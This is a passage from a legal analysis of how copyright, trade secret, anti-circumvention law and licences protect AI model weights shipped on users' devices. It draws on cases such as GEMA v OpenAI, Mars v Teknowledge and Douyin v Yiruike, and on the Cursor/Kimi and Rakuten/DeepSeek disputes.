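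On-device models are also harder to fix. The Munich court accepted that a provider can't easily remove training data from a finished model but still expected OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters that block copied text, along with licences or retraining for later versions. A cloud provider can add a filter or switch to a retrained model for every customer at once, but neither change will reach copies that users have already extracted from their devices.

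Local deployment also makes it easier for rights holders to gather evidence. A publisher that can read a model's weights can test whether the model has memorised its books by checking the probability the model assigns to each word, as Franceschelli and colleagues did with Chomsky's sentence.

The risk is less clear in the United States. Two federal judges ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying. Neither case involved proof that the models reproduced the books in their answers, and the Munich court relied on this difference when it applied US law to Suno's training and rejected fair use. In 2024, a federal judge in California let artists' amended copyright claims proceed in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, so an American court may have to decide whether distributing a model's weights also means distributing the pictures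 used to train it.

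## What do trade secret law and contracts protect once users have the file?

Trade secret law gives a company a strong claim against an employee who leaks its weights, but a weak one against a customer who extracts them from a device they bought. A licence can forbid extraction, but it binds only people who agreed to it. Since copyright may not cover weights, a company that ships a model may have little else to rely on.

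### What makes something a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The owner doesn't have to register it or show that a person wrote it, so weights qualify for trade secret protection more easily than for copyright.

The US federal trade secret statute, which Justia reproduces, protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

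The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets nearly the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can count as secret even when its parts are known, if their exact combination is not. This helps a company that fine-tuned a public checkpoint, because the resulting set of weights is new.

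The weights of a cloud model easily meet these tests if the company limits which staff can access them. Its secrecy measures don't have to be perfect. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a guide to instructing juries in criminal cases, notes that prosecutors must prove that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, but don't have to prove that nobody ever disclosed it.

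Having someone else's trade secret isn't always illegal. The owner has to show that the other person got it by improper means, or used or disclosed it when they had a duty not to. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means.

### Why a buyer may take a product apart

Under the same definition, reverse engineering is not an improper means. The ABA's *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook for US lawyers, describes it as examining a product to work out how it functions, which may let the examiner make a duplicate. Every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering, even when the maker used trade secrets to build the product.

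The usual justification is a comparison with patents. A patent lets an inventor stop everyone else from using an invention, but the inventor has to publish the details and loses the right after about 20 years. A trade secret can last forever without being published, but its owner takes the risk that someone will discover it by honest means.

The EU directive also allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession. But it refers to a person who has no valid duty to limit what they learn, and a contract can create such a duty. Its preamble says that reverse engineering is lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and that other laws may restrict such agreements.

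EU software law imposes one of those restrictions. It lets a lawful user study how a program works to learn the ideas behind it, and a licence can't take that right away. If a company claims copyright in its weights by calling them part of a program, its users would therefore get this right too. The right doesn't cover copying and selling the program.

American courts have been more willing to enforce a ban on reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court upheld such a ban in a licence packaged with design software. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is closer to the problem with weights. ProCD sold telephone listings on a disc, and a customer put them online in breach of the licence. The listings themselves probably had no copyright, but the court enforced the licence.

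Other courts might not enforce such terms. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using its terms to claim copyright-like protection, which only federal law can grant. A licence that says "do not copy these weights" could fail for the same reason. Henderson and Lemley consider this a serious problem for AI companies' terms of use.

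Even an enforceable ban on decompiling may achieve little. A customer who breaks it owes damages for breach of contract, which depend on the company's loss. It is less certain that the customer has also misappropriated a trade secret, because that depends on whether a court reads "do not decompile" as a promise of confidentiality. Many consumer licences do not identify the file as a secret.

### What changes when the product contains the secret

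Software companies have long sold programs without giving up their secrets. They ship object code and keep the readable source code private, and working back from object code to source code is slow.

A company that runs its model on users' devices has to put the model's weights there, and those weights are what a thief wants. The company can still keep its training data, training code and full-precision weights secret on its own servers. But to protect the compressed weights on the device as a trade secret, it has to persuade a judge that a file millions of people have is still secret.

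A company that encrypts the model, holds the key in secure hardware and tells users in the licence that the contents are confidential can argue that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. If it instead leaves a readable file in the app package, as many Android apps do, it will struggle to claim trade secret protection, because anyone who unpacks the app can "readily ascertain" the contents.

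A vendor that installs a customised model for a few business customers is in a better position because it can make each customer sign a confidentiality agreement and limit which employees have access. A signed agreement is a much more convincing promise of secrecy than a consumer's tap on "accept" on a new phone.

Encryption mostly helps to show that information is secret, and doesn't necessarily make it wrong for a buyer to decrypt it. In *Mars v. Teknowledge*, an English case from 1999, Mars sold coin-sorting mechanisms for vending machines, with encrypted data about coins in a memory chip. Teknowledge bought one and decrypted the data. The judge found no breach of confidence, because anyone could buy the machine and anyone with the skill could read the chip. Buyers could tell from the encryption that Mars didn't want them to read the data, but that didn't oblige them to leave it encrypted.

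The case is older than the EU directive, and a contract that forbade decryption might have changed the result. Mars also had claims that the owner of a model's weights may lack, because Teknowledge had admitted infringing Mars's copyright and database right.

Liao's (廖, 2026) *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a Chinese law journal article on whether model parameters should be a new kind of property, argues that the usual justification for allowing reverse engineering doesn't suit weights. The exemption assumes that a competitor must put in considerable effort, which gives the original maker some time to profit. Copying weights takes little effort, and software can do most of it. That is a good reason to change the law, but the US statute doesn't require a minimum amount of effort.

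### When breaking the encryption is itself illegal

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act makes it illegal to break a digital lock that "effectively controls access to a work protected under this title", even if the person who breaks it never copies anything. The statute lists decrypting a file without permission as an example. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act without proof of any loss. Supplying tools to break these locks is also illegal.

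In section 1201, "protected under this title" means protected by copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the section doesn't apply to an encrypted file that contains only weights. The EU's equivalent has a similar limit, but it also covers locks on databases protected by the EU's database right.

A company could try to get around this by pointing to other material behind the lock, such as code packed with the weights. The person who broke the lock would reply that they didn't want the code. US courts disagree about whether that matters. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a 2004 case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit required a connection between breaking the lock and infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010 in *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically.

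The company could also point to protected works that its weights have memorised, but this is as risky here as in a copyright claim, because the owners of those works could quote the admission against it.

The law may not treat a lock as an access control if users can reach the software without opening it. Lexmark, a printer maker, used a secret code to reject other companies' toner cartridges, and claimed that a rival's chip circumvented the control on access to its printer software. An appeals court disagreed in 2004. It compared the code to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory.

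Many apps encrypt the stored model but leave the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, so a thief could make the same argument. The company would answer that searching memory for the decrypted copy counts as bypassing the encryption, which section 1201 also forbids. That answer would be reasonable, because Lexmark had always left its software readable.

The section has exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together, but none of them applies to a rival who only wants the model.

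### Four people with the same weights

Suppose four people each get a copy of one company's on-device model. This table gives the company's best claim against each of them under US law.

| Who has the copy | Company's best claim | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who leaks it | Trade secret misappropriation, and breach of a confidentiality agreement | The weights weren't secret, because customers already had them |
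| A device owner who copies an unencrypted file | Breach of the licence | The file wasn't secret, and the licence term is unenforceable or doesn't cover this |
| A device owner who defeats encryption | Section 1201, and breach of the licence | No copyrighted work was behind the lock, and reverse engineering is lawful |
| A stranger who downloads a reposted copy | Trade secret misappropriation, if they had reason to know about the leak | The secret is already public, and they never agreed to any terms |

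A company suing an employee doesn't need to show that the employee broke into anything, because employees who handle secrets have a duty to keep them. A court can order the employee to stop and award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the act was wilful and malicious. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which carry a maximum of ten years in prison.

The defence in the table works only if the employee leaked the same readable file that customers have, not the full-precision weights or an unreleased model. The person who leaked Miqu worked for one of Mistral's customers, so any claim by Mistral would depend on what that customer and its staff had promised.

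The U.S. Code doesn't count reverse engineering or "any other lawful means of acquisition" as an improper way to get a trade secret. If a device's owner copies a readable model file, the company could argue that this isn't reverse engineering, because the owner hasn't studied anything. But the copying is probably still a lawful means of acquisition if no contract forbids it, so the case depends on the licence. Few companies would sue someone who keeps the copy at home, because that causes almost no loss. A business that builds a product on the copy is a more likely target.

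Hacking laws are hard to use against people who decrypt a model on their own phones, since they have permission to access those phones. If neither section 1201 nor the licence stops them, they may be free to use the weights and even publish them. Publication would end the trade secret for everyone, so the company would want a court order before that happened, but it may not know that anyone has decrypted its model.

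Trade secret law can apply to people who had no contact with the company if they knew, or had reason to know, that a secret came from someone who obtained it improperly or had a duty to protect it. The European Union directive has a similar rule. But if the person who posted the weights had reverse engineered them lawfully, there was no improper conduct for anyone who downloaded them to know about.

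The stranger's best defence, that the file is no longer secret, gets stronger as the file spreads. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could decrypt DVDs, appeared online. It used information extracted from DVD-playing software. The industry sued people who had reposted the program, including Andrew Bunner. A California appeals court reversed the order against Bunner in 2004 because the information had probably spread too widely to still be a trade secret. The court also saw little evidence that the original extraction had been improper.

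Confirming a leak can both help and hurt the owner. After Mistral's chief executive acknowledged where Miqu came from, anyone who downloaded it had reason to know that it was a leak, but people also learned from his statement that the file was worth having. The leaker is still liable for the file's wide distribution, although few individuals could pay what a model cost to train.

### Licences and people who never agreed

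A company that publishes its weights gives up secrecy and can rely only on the licence. Licences for open-source code work through copyright. Nobody may copy the code without permission, so a person who ignores the licence's conditions infringes copyright even if they never agreed to them. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that developers can enforce such conditions through copyright.

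If copyright doesn't cover weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the licence can only work as a contract. Clicking "I agree" on a download page probably forms one, but downloading the same file from a stranger's repost doesn't. The judge in *ProCD* similarly noted that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street.

Some developers try to bind later users to their terms. One of DeepSeek's model licences, on file at ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who redistributes the model to include DeepSeek's use restrictions in their own agreement with the next user. This works as long as every redistributor complies. If someone reposts the weights without terms, DeepSeek can make a claim against that person, but it has no contract with the people who download the repost.

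Wide distribution makes enforcement even harder. Liao reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and made over 170,000 models from them. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but none had gone to court for money or an injunction.

### Two disputes from March 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying what the model was built from. Within hours, a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. Cursor said its own additional training accounted for about three quarters of the computing behind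 Composer 2.

Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use but requires the largest products to credit the model. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5, according to the clause quoted in Willison (2026), *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. Cursor announced in late 2025 that its annualised revenue was more than $1 billion, which put it well over the revenue threshold.

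That looks like a breach, but Moonshot didn't treat it as one. In a post that Willison reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, but the terms of this agreement aren't known. According to Dataconomy, Cursor said it was following the licence and called its failure to mention Kimi "a miss". The episode is good evidence that Cursor disclosed its use of Kimi poorly, but not that it stole the model.

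Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July under a stricter licence than its previous one. Willison reports that a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use.

The other dispute involved Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. On March 17, Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 under an Apache licence and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The Japanese government had paid part of the training cost. In the announcement, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but didn't name DeepSeek. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on other countries' use of Chinese models, reports that a few hours later developers found DeepSeek's name in the model's configuration file.

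A configuration file describes a model's architecture, which anyone can reuse with newly trained weights, so a matching file doesn't prove that the weights were copied. Rakuten says its model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time, the same as DeepSeek V3. Because training such a model from scratch is expensive, this match makes it very likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, but comparing the weights directly would be better evidence.

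*Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), from the consumer technology site King of Computer Media, reports that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT licence from the files and, after criticism, added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Rakuten's announcement and model description don't confirm this.

Whether Rakuten broke a licence may depend on which version of DeepSeek V3 it used. DeepSeek released the first version in December 2024 under its own model licence, with restrictions that users had to pass on. The Apache licence doesn't contain those restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) describes an update released the following March under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and licence text with every copy. If DeepSeek has no copyright in the weights,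 it might not be able to enforce even that requirement, except for any of its code that Rakuten included.

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have sued. In both disputes, public criticism got a response faster than a court could have.

### A Chinese court protects a model on users' phones

One court has ruled for the owner of a model that a rival allegedly copied from an app. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turned users' faces into cartoon characters in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike, which ran the camera app B612, launched a very similar effect. Douyin's operator sued for more than 5 million yuan.

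On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court based its decision on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause about honest business conduct, rather than on copyright. The court held that Douyin's investment in the model's architecture and parameters had given it a competitive advantage that the law protects. Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters without permission and so avoided the cost of drawing training data and training a model.

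The court didn't need direct proof of copying. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court considered whether Yiruike could have obtained the model, how similar the two models were and whether Yiruike could show its own development work. It found copying highly probable, and Yiruike offered no adequate evidence to the contrary. China's Supreme People's Court later chose the case as an example for other courts.

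Liao agrees with the court's result but not its reasoning. Douyin's model ran on users' phones, so it might not have been secret enough for trade secret law to protect it. Chinese law also allows people to take apart a product they bought openly, and Yiruike may have done that. The court used the general clause to forbid something that a more specific law might have permitted, and didn't fully explain why.

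The technical evidence also has a gap. The "parameters" the court listed included the number of channels in each layer and the size of its filters. As Liao points out, engineers choose these settings before training, so they aren't learned weights. Two models can share all of them and still have completely different weights. Some technical commentators suspect that Yiruike trained its model on the outputs of Douyin's. If they are right, the court was wrong to find that Yiruike used the parameters directly.

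The ruling also depends on the two companies competing for the same users, so it would be hard to apply to a hobbyist who posted the model online or a hospital that retrained it to read scans. Courts in other countries may not follow the ruling. Britain has no general law against unfair competition, and US courts have interpreted their nearest equivalent very narrowly.

Liao would prefer a new ten-year exclusive right in model parameters. It would cover taking and using the weights themselves, even by someone who doesn't compete with the owner, but it wouldn't cover distillation. Anyone could still reverse engineer a model for research, evaluation or safety testing.

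To show why developers need this right, Liao compares the $8.51 million cost of training GPT-3.5 with a cost of less than $2,000 to steal its complete parameter matrix. The second figure is from Carlini's team, who estimated the cost of stealing only the last layer. The comparison would be fairer for a model like Douyin's, because a thief who finds a readable copy on a phone gets every layer for free.
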